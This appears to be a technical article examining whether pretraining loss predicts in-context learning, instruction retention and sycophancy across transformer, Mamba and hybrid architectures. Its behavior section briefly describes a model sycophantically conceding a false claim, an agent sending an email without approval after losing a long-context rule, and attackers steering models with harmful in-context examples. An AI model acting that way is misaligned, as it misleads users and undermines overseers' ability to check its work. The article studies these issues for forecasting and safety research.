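# Pretraining Loss as a Predictor of Alignment-Relevant Behavior Across Model Architectures

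## Loss, architecture and the three behaviors in question

Pretraining loss is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers adjust the network's weights so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. The loss falls as the predictions improve. Developers monitor the loss throughout a run, use it to judge design changes, and often start from it when forecasting what a larger model will do.

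For several years nearly every large language model used the transformer architecture, so forecasters seldom had to ask whether a given loss meant the same thing in a different architecture. Several of the largest open models of 2026 replace most of the transformer's attention layers with layers that have a different kind of memory. Some behavior that matters for alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend) plausibly depends on the kind of memory a model has.

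### Loss and perplexity

To compute the loss, an evaluator takes text that the model did not see in training (held-out text), finds the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.303, so the loss is their average, 1.46 nats per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

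Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.46, or about 4.3. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. As a real example, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models of about 340 million weights on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. Their transformer had a loss of 2.39 nats on ordinary held-out tokens, a perplexity of about 11.

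Both figures depend on the text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so comparing them across different texts or tokenizers is misleading. They are also averages, so a second model that gave the three tokens above probabilities of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.2 would have exactly the same loss, although it did much worse on the first token and better on the other two.

### Why forecasts start from loss

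When developers keep the training recipe fixed and use more compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve, close to a power law that levels off toward a floor. A team can fit the curve to a few small runs and predict the loss of a much larger one before starting it. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict because they often stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then climb.

Measuring loss also takes almost no extra compute, since training calculates it anyway. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) plots training loss, measured on the text the model is currently learning from, at every logged step of an 18-trillion-token run that ended in November 2026. Training loss stays close to validation loss (loss on held-out text) as long as the run rarely repeats text. Loss is precise enough to settle small engineering questions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026)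 describes pretraining a model largely in a 4-bit number format. To check that the low precision did little harm, the team branched off segments in 16-bit precision after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and compared the losses, which differed by less than 0.4 percent on average. Developers also use loss to judge architecture changes. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) reports secondhand that one new component of the open model Kimi K3 slightly but consistently improved validation loss and benchmark results, for about 4 percent more training cost.

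Measuring behavior takes more work than measuring loss. An evaluator has to collect test prompts, run the model on each of them, sometimes for many steps, and find a reliable way to grade the results. When Kimi, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, compared its model with rivals at speeding up code for graphics chips, each model got up to 24 hours in its own sandbox. Behavioral results also depend on the agent program used to run the model, a choice that measuring loss doesn't involve. According to the model card for *Kimi K3*, the model scored 72.9 on an in-house coding benchmark with one agent program and 73.7 with another.

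Some behavior is also hard to test until late in development. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but isn't trained to act as an assistant until post-training. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA first extended the context (the amount of text the model can take in at once) to a million tokens. Post-training then began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. In the last stage, NVIDIA distilled the skills of more than ten specialized teacher models into the final model.

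Post-training can change a model's behavior considerably without any change to its pretraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Kimi reports that it scored 61.2 percent on an internal test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95 percent for K3. The two models share one pretraining run and one architecture, so neither pretraining loss nor architecture could have predicted the gain. A fair test of architecture therefore has to compare base models or models given the same post-training.

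### Softmax attention and its growing cache

Transformers use softmax attention to draw on earlier text. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers). The key serves as a label for the token, the value is the content that the layer can pass on, and the query describes what the current position needs. The output at position t is a weighted average of the values at all positions so far:

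oₜ = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ)

The dot product qₜ·kᵢ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. The exponential magnifies differences between dot products. With just two keys, whose dot products with the query are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, a ratio of more than seven to one. If one key matches the query well enough, the layer can pick out a single token from thousands.

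Any later query might match any earlier key, so the model must keep the key and value of every token it has read. This key-value cache grows by one entry per token in every attention layer, and each new token must be compared with all the entries. In training, where the model handles all positions of a text together, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

### Fixed-state models

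Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalization, which leaves the plain dot product as the weight. The layer can then do the multiplications in a different order: it adds up products of keys and values as it goes, and applies the query to the total. Lindqvist and Orvieto write the result as a recurrence:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, with output oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The matrix S is the layer's state and contains everything the layer retains of the text. Adding kₜvₜᵀ to S stores the value vₜ under the key kₜ, and multiplying S by a query reads from it. S stays the same size regardless of the text's length, so each new token takes the same amount of computation.

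The layer loses clean separation between entries. Suppose S stores v₁ under k₁ and v₂ under k₂, and both keys have length 1. A query equal to k₁ returns v₁ + (k₁·k₂)v₂. The second term vanishes only if the keys are perpendicular, and a space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular keys. In a long text the keys must therefore overlap, so a query returns traces of other entries. The simple recurrence also never removes anything.

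Later designs add ways of erasing. The forget gate shrinks the old state at each step:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The layer computes αₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current input, so the rate of forgetting can vary with the text. If αₜ stays at 0.99, an entry retains 37 percent of its strength after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000.

The delta rule erases more selectively:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

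Here I is the identity matrix, and βₜ sets how much the new value replaces the value already stored under the same key. With βₜ = 1 and a key of length 1, the new value replaces the old one completely, and values stored under perpendicular keys don't change. If a text puts a meeting at three o'clock and later moves it to five, the simple recurrence returns a blend of the two times, while the delta rule can overwrite the first with the second.

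Gated DeltaNet combines the forget gate with the delta rule. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that doubles β in the erasing term, so that a step can reverse the sign of stored content as well as shrink it. This lets the model track a changing situation step by step, such as which of several cups hides a ball after a long series of swaps. The paper cites theoretical work showing that transformers, plain linear attention and Mamba cannot express some problems of this kind, so the differences between architectures do not all favor attention.

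State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, have a separate origin from the designs above. Lindqvist and Orvieto note that both kinds of model update their state in similar ways, though their layers are built differently. All of these designs are fixed-state models, meaning that everything they retain from the text has to fit in a memory of constant size.

### How large the difference in memory is

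Merrill and colleagues calculate how much memory one layer needs during text generation, using the layer dimensions of Olmo 3, a transformer with seven billion weights. They assume 16-bit numbers and, for the two kinds of layer that keep every token, a context of 32,000 tokens.

| Layer | Numbers stored | Memory | Relative to Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 268.4 million | 512 MiB | 485× |
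| Grouped-query attention (heads share keys and values) | 67.1 million | 128 MiB | 121× |
| Grouped-query attention over the last 4,096 tokens only | 8.39 million | 16 MiB | 15.2× |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.55 million | 1.05 MiB | 1× |

The top figure follows from the design. Multi-head attention runs 32 lookups ("heads") in parallel, and each stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 8,192 numbers per token in the context. The Gated DeltaNet layer has 30 heads, each with a state of 96 by 192 numbers, for a total of 552,960 numbers, about as many as the full attention layer stores for 67 tokens. Doubling the context to 64,000 tokens would increase the attention layer's storage to 1 GiB and leave the Gated DeltaNet layer's at 1.05 MiB.

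How much a layer can recall depends on more than the size of its state, since a trained layer may compress well and discard what it will not need. But a model with only fixed-state layers cannot hold an exact copy of an arbitrarily long text. Merrill and colleagues cite this limit to explain why such models have trouble with copying and recall.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model mixes fixed-state layers with softmax-attention layers. A common pattern puts three fixed-state layers before each softmax-attention layer, so that a quarter of the layers keep a full cache and the others add almost nothing to it. Olmo Hybrid follows this pattern, and the Allen Institute for AI built it to closely resemble Olmo 3. Hybrids are now ordinary products. According to the Interconnects newsletter post *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use the Gated DeltaNet approach for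 their fixed-state layers, while IBM's Granite 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano use Mamba layers.

*Kimi K3*, a hybrid model with 2.8 trillion weights and a context of about a million tokens, uses Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, in 69 of its 93 layers and a compressed form of softmax attention in the other 24. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, combines Mamba and attention layers. On tasks with a long output, NVIDIA found that it generated text 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen 3.5, which is also a hybrid, at comparable accuracy. We can't attribute the whole speedup to the Mamba layers, because the models differ in size and in many other ways, but NVIDIA names less attention computation and a smaller cache as a major reason for it.

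*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that softmax attention performs the retrieval in hybrid models, while the fixed-state linear-attention layers help build the query and so influence what the model retrieves. The finding held for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. This interaction between layers makes a hybrid's behavior hard to deduce from its parts.

Marin 535B-A23B, the model that Dial describes, still uses attention throughout, although three of every four attention layers cover only the last 2,048 tokens. Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their architectures. Interconnects put the chance that one of the three frontier models uses recurrent layers at roughly 50%, but called this a total guess. Anyone who forecasts such a model's behavior from its loss may therefore not know its architecture.

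### Three behaviors

In-context learning means doing a task better because of examples or information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A moderator might show a model five forum posts, each labeled "allowed" or "removed" under a policy the model has never seen, and ask it to label a sixth. If the examples make the right label more likely, the model has learned in context. People exercise much of their control over a finished model this way, through what they put in the prompt. An attacker can use harmful examples in the same way, so a developer who misjudges how strongly a model learns from its context may also misjudge how easily an attacker can make it misbehave.

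In-context learning relies partly on associative recall, the retrieval of something seen earlier from a partial cue. In an example from Lindqvist and Orvieto, a model reads that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen and later has to answer where she left it. Softmax attention suits this task because the fact is still in the cache under its own key. A fixed-state model has to store the fact before it sees the question and keep later text from overwriting it.

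Instruction retention means continuing to obey an instruction after a lot more text has followed it. Suppose a company tells its AI agent at the start never to send an email without approval, and the agent then works through 60,000 tokens of web pages and error logs. If the agent then sends an email without approval, retention has failed. Developers commonly put safety rules at the start of the context, and they now advertise models for long autonomous work with contexts of a million tokens, so a rule can be very far back in the context when it applies.

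Here the update equations give some reason to expect a difference between architectures. With a forget gate at a constant 0.999, no measurable trace of the rule would remain after 60,000 tokens. At 0.99999, more than half of its strength would remain, and training can in principle produce such gates for important content. A transformer keeps the rule in its cache, but the rule then shares attention weight with 60,000 other entries. The equations don't determine which kind of model forgets its instructions sooner in practice.

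Sycophancy means agreeing with the user's stated view, or giving in to their pushback, when the model would otherwise answer differently. For example, a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then apologizes and agrees when the user says it is surely Sydney. The harm is greater when the user is a patient with a mistaken theory about a symptom, or an engineer who wants to hear that a flawed design is safe. Sycophancy also weakens human oversight, because people who check a model's work by questioning it may get their own opinions back. There is no obvious link between architecture and sycophancy in the memory equations. Post-training is a more plausible cause, since it often rewards answers that people like. Architecture could still have an indirect effect, because a model must take in the user's opinion from the context before it can defer to it.

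The question is whether two models with different architectures but the same pretraining loss are also equally good at learning from examples in the prompt and at following instructions over long contexts, and whether they agree equally often with users who are wrong. Both losses are measured on the same held-out text with the same tokenizer.

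## What equal loss guarantees and what it leaves open

Pretraining loss would be sufficient for predicting a model's behavior, with respect to architecture, if a forecaster who knew the loss could not improve the prediction by also learning the architecture. This claim has stronger and weaker versions, and an experiment can refute one without refuting the others.

### Exact and practical sufficiency

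Let L be a model's loss, A its architecture, and B a behavioral score, such as the share of instructions the model still follows after 60,000 tokens. The exact claim is that

P(B | L, A) = P(B | L)

The probabilities are taken over training runs. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds, which typically set the starting weights and the order of the data, produce slightly different models and scores. If the exact claim held, transformers and Mamba models with a loss of 2.4 nats would have the same average score and the same spread around it. A single reproducible difference would refute the claim, and it is almost certainly false for some behaviors. For example, a long enough copying test will exceed a fixed-state model's memory, so the model will score lower than a transformer that copies well, even if their losses are equal.

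The practical claim is about forecasting error. A forecaster fits a curve that predicts B from L across many models, then adds a term for architecture and checks how much the error on new models shrinks. If the error falls only from 5 points to 4.9, the exact claim is false, but the forecaster can predict almost as accurately without architecture. If it falls from 5 points to 2, the forecaster needs to know the architecture. The result also depends on which models are in the fit. An architecture gap of a few points may look minor across a wide range of losses, because most of the variation in behavior may follow loss, but the same gap may be the largest remaining difference among models with nearly the same loss.

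Loss can predict behavior poorly and still be sufficient with respect to architecture. If sycophancy scores vary widely at every level of loss, for reasons unrelated to architecture, then knowing a model's architecture won't improve the forecast.

It also matters whether evaluators measure behavior before or after post-training. Even if two base models with equal loss behave alike, they may behave differently after identical post-training, because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways and respond differently to the same updates. Researchers can test in-context learning on base models, but for sycophancy, behavior after post-training matters more.

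### The guarantee on ordinary text

Two models with equal loss are guaranteed to make similar predictions on average if that loss is close to the lowest possible value. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, the average uncertainty that a perfect predictor would still have, because most sentences can continue in several ways. A model's loss equals this entropy plus an excess d, which is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true next-token distribution p and the model's distribution q, or the average of log(p/q) over the text.

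A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts KL divergence into total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the total variation is 0.2. The argument for two models with the same shortfall d takes three steps:

1. In any one context, the total variation between p and a model's distribution is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.
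2. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so over the whole text each model's expected total variation from p is at most √(d/2).
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two models is at most the sum of their distances from p, which is 2√(d/2) = √(2d).

With d = 0.02 nats, the bound is √0.04, or 0.2. This means that for any set of next tokens, such as all those that could begin a refusal, the probabilities the two models give to that set differ by at most 20 percentage points on average over ordinary text. The derivation makes no assumption about architecture, so it applies equally to a transformer and a Mamba model. The bound is a worst case, and the real difference may be much smaller.

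Nobody knows d for natural text, because it depends on the unknown true distribution (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *The Coverage Principle*), but it can be roughly estimated. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) takes the lowest loss that any of its models reached on 10,000 text excerpts and gets an entropy of about 0.71 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The true entropy may be lower, so shortfalls calculated from this figure are probably too small. Even so, a model only 0.05 bits per byte above it would have a shortfall of about 0.14 nats per token, assuming four bytes per token, and the bound would be 0.53. At d = 0.5 the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation, so it no longer rules anything out.

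### Rare tokens, unusual prompts and long answers

The bound is an average over the test text, and the prompts that matter for alignment are rarely typical of that text. If a certain kind of passage makes up a fraction f of the text, a model's average shortfall on those passages can be as high as d/f, because KL divergence is never negative. The bound for those passages then loosens to √(2d/f). With d = 0.02, it is 0.63 when f is 10 percent and reaches 1 when f is 4 percent. Conversations in which a user insists on a false claim surely make up much less than 4 percent of a pretraining corpus, so two models with equal loss could behave completely differently in them without violating the bound.

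The same averaging hides large deficits on particular tokens. Suppose one model is worse than another by 1 nat on one token in every thousand. On those tokens it might give the right answer a probability of 0.22 where the other gives 0.60. This raises its average loss by only 0.001 nats, and an advantage of about 0.001 nats on each of the remaining tokens would cancel the difference. Chance variation between runs can easily be larger than this. *Muon Meets Mamba* (Battalov, Kramin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Mamba-2 model from two random seeds with a standard optimizer, and the final losses had a standard deviation of 0.010 nats. Such a deficit could occur on the word "kitchen" in an answer about where Maya left her notebook, and recall experiments have measured gaps of this sort between attention and fixed-state models.

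Shortfalls also add up over a long answer. Over H tokens the total is H × d, and the difference between the two models' complete answers is at most √(2Hd). With d = 0.02, this bound reaches 1 after 25 tokens, or about a sentence. The bound may be far too pessimistic, however. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the total KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but the models still found good answers across the lengths tested.

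Their explanation is that success depends on the distribution of the errors more than on their average. They define a coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt and y is a full response drawn from the data. The profile gives the share of good responses that the model makes at least N times too rare. The KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the same ratio, and two models can have the same mean but very different tails. Suppose model 1 makes every good response e (about 2.7) times too rare, while model 2 gives nine-tenths of them the right probability and makes the rest e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times too rare. Both have a KL divergence of 1 nat per response. Sampling 100 responses and keeping the best will probably work well with model 1, but in a tenth of cases model 2 will almost never produce the response needed.

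In the graph-reasoning experiment, KL divergence fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. With many samples per prompt, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one. The experiment used a single artificial task, but the argument is still relevant to post-training, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model sometimes produces. Two base models with equal loss may therefore differ in which responses reinforcement learning can reward.

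### Equal loss within one architecture

Experiments on models of a single type show how much behavior can vary when architecture isn't the cause. The clearest early case is *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), in which Liu, Xie and colleagues generated text from an artificial grammar. This let them calculate the true probability of every token and the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. Their models filled in a hidden token in the middle of a sentence instead of predicting the next one. They trained one transformer with 235 million weights in the ordinary way, and another of the same design with an added objective meant to spoil its later usefulness without raising its loss.

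The team tested each model by training a linear classifier on its internal activations to identify grammatical categories in the sentence. They also included an idealized "lookup table" whose internal representation consists only of the correct probabilities.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
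| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table with perfect loss did worst. The two transformers' shortfalls are about 0.008 and 0.010 nats, so by the earlier bound, their predictions on ordinary text from this grammar can differ by no more than 0.13 on average. The two models gave similar outputs but stored the information behind them differently, and the classifier depended on how they stored it. The experiment is therefore evidence against the post-training version of the sufficiency claim and has little bearing on the version for base models.

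No developer would add an objective designed to make a model less useful, but Liu and colleagues also found differences at nearly equal loss without one. Larger models beat smaller ones by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on three kinds of generated text, and accuracy kept rising for a while after the loss had stopped falling. The better models sat in flatter regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training drifts toward such regions once it reaches the minimum. Real pretraining runs stop well short of the minimum, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them.

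More recent work uses natural text and ordinary training choices. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. They compared versions of OLMo-2-1B, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, after 210 billion tokens of pretraining, then fine-tuned each version the same way on six reasoning datasets.

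| Weight decay | Validation loss (nats) | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual default) | 2.6088 | 61% | 3rd |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | 1st |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | 2nd |

Before fine-tuning, the three models ranked in order of loss, with the lowest-loss model first. Afterward, that model ranked last. The rankings come from different tests (five commonsense benchmarks before, reasoning questions after), so they don't show a reversal on the same task. Still, anyone who chose a base model by loss would have picked the wrong one for this fine-tuning. Han and colleagues report that more weight decay than the default also helped when they fine-tuned models on instructions for handling harmful requests.

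There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The version with the default setting came from another project, the models had at most 4 billion weights, and the only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Across the study, models with lower loss still tended to perform better after fine-tuning. The authors expect that for very large models with long training, the benefit of a much lower loss may outweigh that of easier adaptation.

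The shape of a transformer can also affect how its loss relates to its benchmark scores, even before post-training. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two standard transformers with 3 billion weights each, trained on 250 billion tokens. One had 512 layers and the other had 128 layers of twice the width. (They count each attention and feed-forward step as a layer.) The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but average scores over 14 benchmarks were almost identical, at 52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one.

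The averages hide differences on individual tests. The deep model did better on grade-school math problems (38.1 against 35.3) and on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (52.9 against 51.5). The wide model did better on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning (65.5 against 63.5). The losses appear only as curves in a figure, and the deep model trained at twice the peak learning rate, so depth may not be the sole cause. Even so, it would be hard to tell from the losses which model was better at math.

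A third result comes from Mamba-2, a fixed-state model. Battalov and colleagues trained versions with 130 million weights on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. One run used AdamW, the usual optimizer, throughout, and the other used Muon, a newer optimizer, for one group of weight matrices. The Muon run finished with a loss 0.017 nats lower (2.8853 versus 2.9027), but the resulting model was not clearly more accurate. Over seven benchmarks it averaged 42.0 percent and the AdamW model 41.7, and each model scored higher on some of the tests.

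This is weaker evidence against loss as a predictor than it may seem, because a forecaster would expect a gap of 0.017 nats to make little difference. Several scores were also close to guessing, including 49.3 and 51.6 percent on Winogrande, where each question has two options. The more interesting result is on LAMBADA, where a model must use the wider context to predict the last word of a passage. The model with the higher loss scored 27.6 percent and the other scored 25.5. That gap is about two and a half standard errors, but it could still be luck, because this was one of seven tests and each optimizer had only one run.

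All these comparisons cover fairly narrow ranges of loss. They show that loss doesn't reliably predict which of two similar models will do better, but it may still predict well across models whose losses differ by half a nat or more. They also leave the sufficiency claim about architecture open. If changing the optimizer or weight decay can move a score by several points at nearly equal loss, then a gap of several points between a transformer and a Mamba model isn't yet evidence that architecture matters.

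### The baseline that a comparison of architectures needs

A test of sufficiency therefore has to measure how much models of the same architecture differ at the same loss. Kishino and colleagues give a first idea of the scale. They estimated the KL divergence between many pairs of models by comparing how the two models' log-probabilities vary from text to text. They first subtracted each model's average log-probability, so the estimate excludes differences in average loss and captures much of how models with equal loss can still differ.

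Among seven copies of Pythia-410M, a small open transformer, that differed only in random seed, the median divergence between two copies was 0.12 bits per byte, about a sixth of the text's estimated entropy. Pythia-410M differed from the 1-billion-weight version by 0.28 and from the 6.9-billion version by 1.7. Fine-tuning moved a model by a median of 0.40 across 66 pairs, and two models picked at random from a large collection differed by 2.2. The random pairs differed in training data, size and loss as well as architecture, so the 2.2 figure can't be used to estimate the effect of architecture alone.

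Models trained from different seeds differ more in their predictions on some tokens than on others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of each of several Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights. The loss fell throughout training, but between about step 256 and step 2,000, as the models began to use context, predictions from different seeds grew less alike. They later converged again for the larger models, but for the smallest they ended about as far apart as they had started. By the end of training, predictions agreed fairly well across seeds on frequent words and function words such as "the", but differed more on infrequent tokens than they had before training.

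Differences in memory between architectures should show up on names and unusual facts, which are among the infrequent tokens. A baseline from average text would understate the chance variation on these tokens, so researchers need to measure that variation on the behavior they are testing. Suppose five transformers with the same loss score 68, 70, 71, 73 and 74 percent on a test of instruction retention. A single Mamba model with that loss that scores 69 percent is not evidence that architecture matters. If five such Mamba models average 65 percent, with a similar spread, the gap of about 6 points is four times its standard error and is hard to attribute to chance.

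Repeating runs with new seeds is not quite enough, because developers usually tune the learning rate and other settings separately for each architecture. The results on weight decay and optimizers suggest that such settings can shift behavior by themselves. A good baseline would therefore include models of one architecture trained with several reasonable recipes, but this would take a lot of computing time. Han and colleagues used eight H100 chips for two weeks to train each OLMo-2 model on 210 billion tokens, so five runs of each of two architectures would take 20 weeks on the same hardware. Battalov and colleagues used two seeds for their short runs but only one for the run of 50 billion tokens.

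## Llama, GPT and Mamba on one curve: the case that architecture hardly matters

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) present the strongest evidence that a forecaster can ignore architecture. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. When transformers and Mamba models were trained on the same data and had the same loss on one body of text, they also had nearly the same loss on other texts and on multiple-choice questions. The comparison builds on a pattern others had found within a single architecture.

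### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 transformers of the OLMo design, with 20 million to 1.7 billion weights, on six datasets that ranged from educational web pages to pure code. They plotted each model's loss on the kind of text it had trained on against its loss on some other text. For each pair of texts, the points lay close to a smooth curve, a shifted power law:

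L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the model's loss on text like its training data, and L₁ is its loss on the other text. E₀ and E₁ are the losses that training on this dataset would approach on each text with unlimited data and model size. K sets the scale of the relationship, and κ (kappa) sets how much the curve bends, with κ = 1 giving a straight line.

Suppose E₀ is 2 nats, E₁ is 2.5, K is 1.5 and κ is 0.8. A model with a loss of 3 on its own kind of text would have a loss of 4 on the other. If L₀ fell to 2.5 and then to 2.25, L₁ would fall to 3.36 and then to 2.99. Because κ is below 1, L₁ falls more per unit of L₀ as L₀ gets lower. Brandfonbrener and colleagues usually found this shape on multiple-choice tests. For models trained on little or no code, they found the opposite on pure code, where further progress on English helped less and less.

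The floor E₁ depends on the training data. Even an unlimited model trained only on English web pages would predict code worse than one trained on code, so each training dataset has its own curve.

The curves can also be used to make predictions, though their accuracy varies. The team predicted how a 3.3-billion-weight model trained on a new dataset would perform, using eight small runs on that dataset and earlier runs on another. The best method's error averaged 1.2 percent for the loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the best method was off by 10.2 percent.

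All of these models shared one architecture. If a second architecture had the same K, κ, E₀ and E₁, L₀ alone would be enough to predict L₁. If its curve lay higher or lower, a forecaster would also need to know the model's architecture.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba models from scratch, in nine sizes each, from about 60 million to 420 million weights. They used three training datasets: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web text) and a version of The Pile (a mixed collection) without copyrighted material. They also studied models released by other groups, including GPT-style transformers with up to 20 billion weights and Mamba and Mamba-2 models with up to 2.8 billion.

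The team started from a base setup, such as Llama on FineWeb-Edu, changed one part of it and trained new models. If the new models fell on the old curve, the change had made no difference to how one loss translates into another. To compare architectures, they kept the training data and tokenizer the same. They fitted each curve to between 200 and 800 checkpoints.

They summarized the results as the area between two fitted curves, with loss in bits per byte, over the range from 0 to 2.

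| Change from the base setup | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length in training | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

The range is 2 wide, so the average gap between the curves is half the area, or 0.11 bits per byte for a change of data and 0.01 for a change of architecture. At four bytes per token, these gaps are about 0.30 and 0.03 nats per token. The other rows provide the kind of baseline a test of sufficiency needs. Replacing Llama with Mamba moved the curve about as far as changing the optimizer settings or the model size did.

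In an earlier version of the paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues named both the data and the tokenizer as factors that determine the curve. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they conclude that the data determines the curve and list the tokenizer among the factors that generally have limited impact. The unit of loss may partly explain the difference, because loss per token changes with the tokenizer while bits per byte largely does not. Their position on architecture is the same across versions, and they recommend selecting the data carefully and choosing the architecture for training efficiency.

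The 6,000 checkpoints are somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many come from the same training runs and are far from independent. They also cover a wide range of losses, from early training onward, which makes a modest gap between architectures hard to see. Llama and GPT are both transformers with softmax attention, so the only large architectural difference is between them and the two generations of Mamba. The study included no linear-attention or hybrid models.

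The main comparisons also average the loss over several tests, which can hide differences on individual tests. An appendix plots some of the curves for individual datasets, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited there too.

### Short questions with no examples

*LLMs on the Line* used standard multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag, COPA, WinoGrande, PIQA, SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA test everyday reasoning, such as working out which of two events caused a third or which person a pronoun refers to. OpenBookQA, the two ARC sets and MMLU test school or academic knowledge. Most questions are at most a few sentences long.

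None of these tests measures the three behaviors at issue here. The prompts contained no worked examples, so the tests didn't measure learning from examples. No question gives an instruction that the model must still follow thousands of tokens later, and no user states an opinion or objects to an answer. The study varied the training context length only between 1,024 and 3,076 tokens. Mamba differs most from a transformer in its fixed-size state, which can easily retain a 50-token question, so these tests do little to test that difference. Mamba and Pythia, one of the GPT-style families in the study, do perform differently when they have to copy longer passages.

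Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that architectures trained on the same data may learn very similar internal representations, but they call it an open question whether the shared curves imply similar behavior. They consider it unlikely that larger models or longer contexts would change the result.

Newer evidence makes that confidence look premature. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 64 training runs of transformers and linear models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, each on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of the same data. Standard benchmarks showed several differences between architectures in these runs that were nearly absent in runs with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. The largest models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were smaller still, with 420 million weights and about 8 billion training tokens. However, the 64 runs could have ended at different losses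 despite their matched data and closely aligned designs. Some of the benchmark differences may reflect those differences in loss, and a forecaster who knew the losses could have predicted them.

The mix of training data may also conceal differences between architectures. *How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (2025) found that different architectures performed almost identically on tests after pretraining on a mixture of domains, but it calls the impression that architecture doesn't matter an illusion. In its experiments, replacing the keys in attention, or both the keys and the queries, with learned constants prevented the layer from comparing tokens by their content and substantially reduced the models' basic capabilities. FineWeb-Edu, C4 and The Pile all cover many subjects, so a similar effect could have brought the curves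 in *LLMs on the Line* closer together.

### From the loss on an answer to the choice of an answer

Even on these short questions, the curves predict a loss, which the researchers calculated only from the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The answer a model picks also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.3, a loss of 1.20 nats. One gives its most likely wrong answer 0.2 and so picks correctly, while the other gives a wrong answer 0.4 and picks that.

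A model's loss on a test can be predictable even when its answers are no better than chance. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC-Challenge (the harder science set) or OpenBookQA, but the power law fit their losses on those two tests as well as it did on the others.

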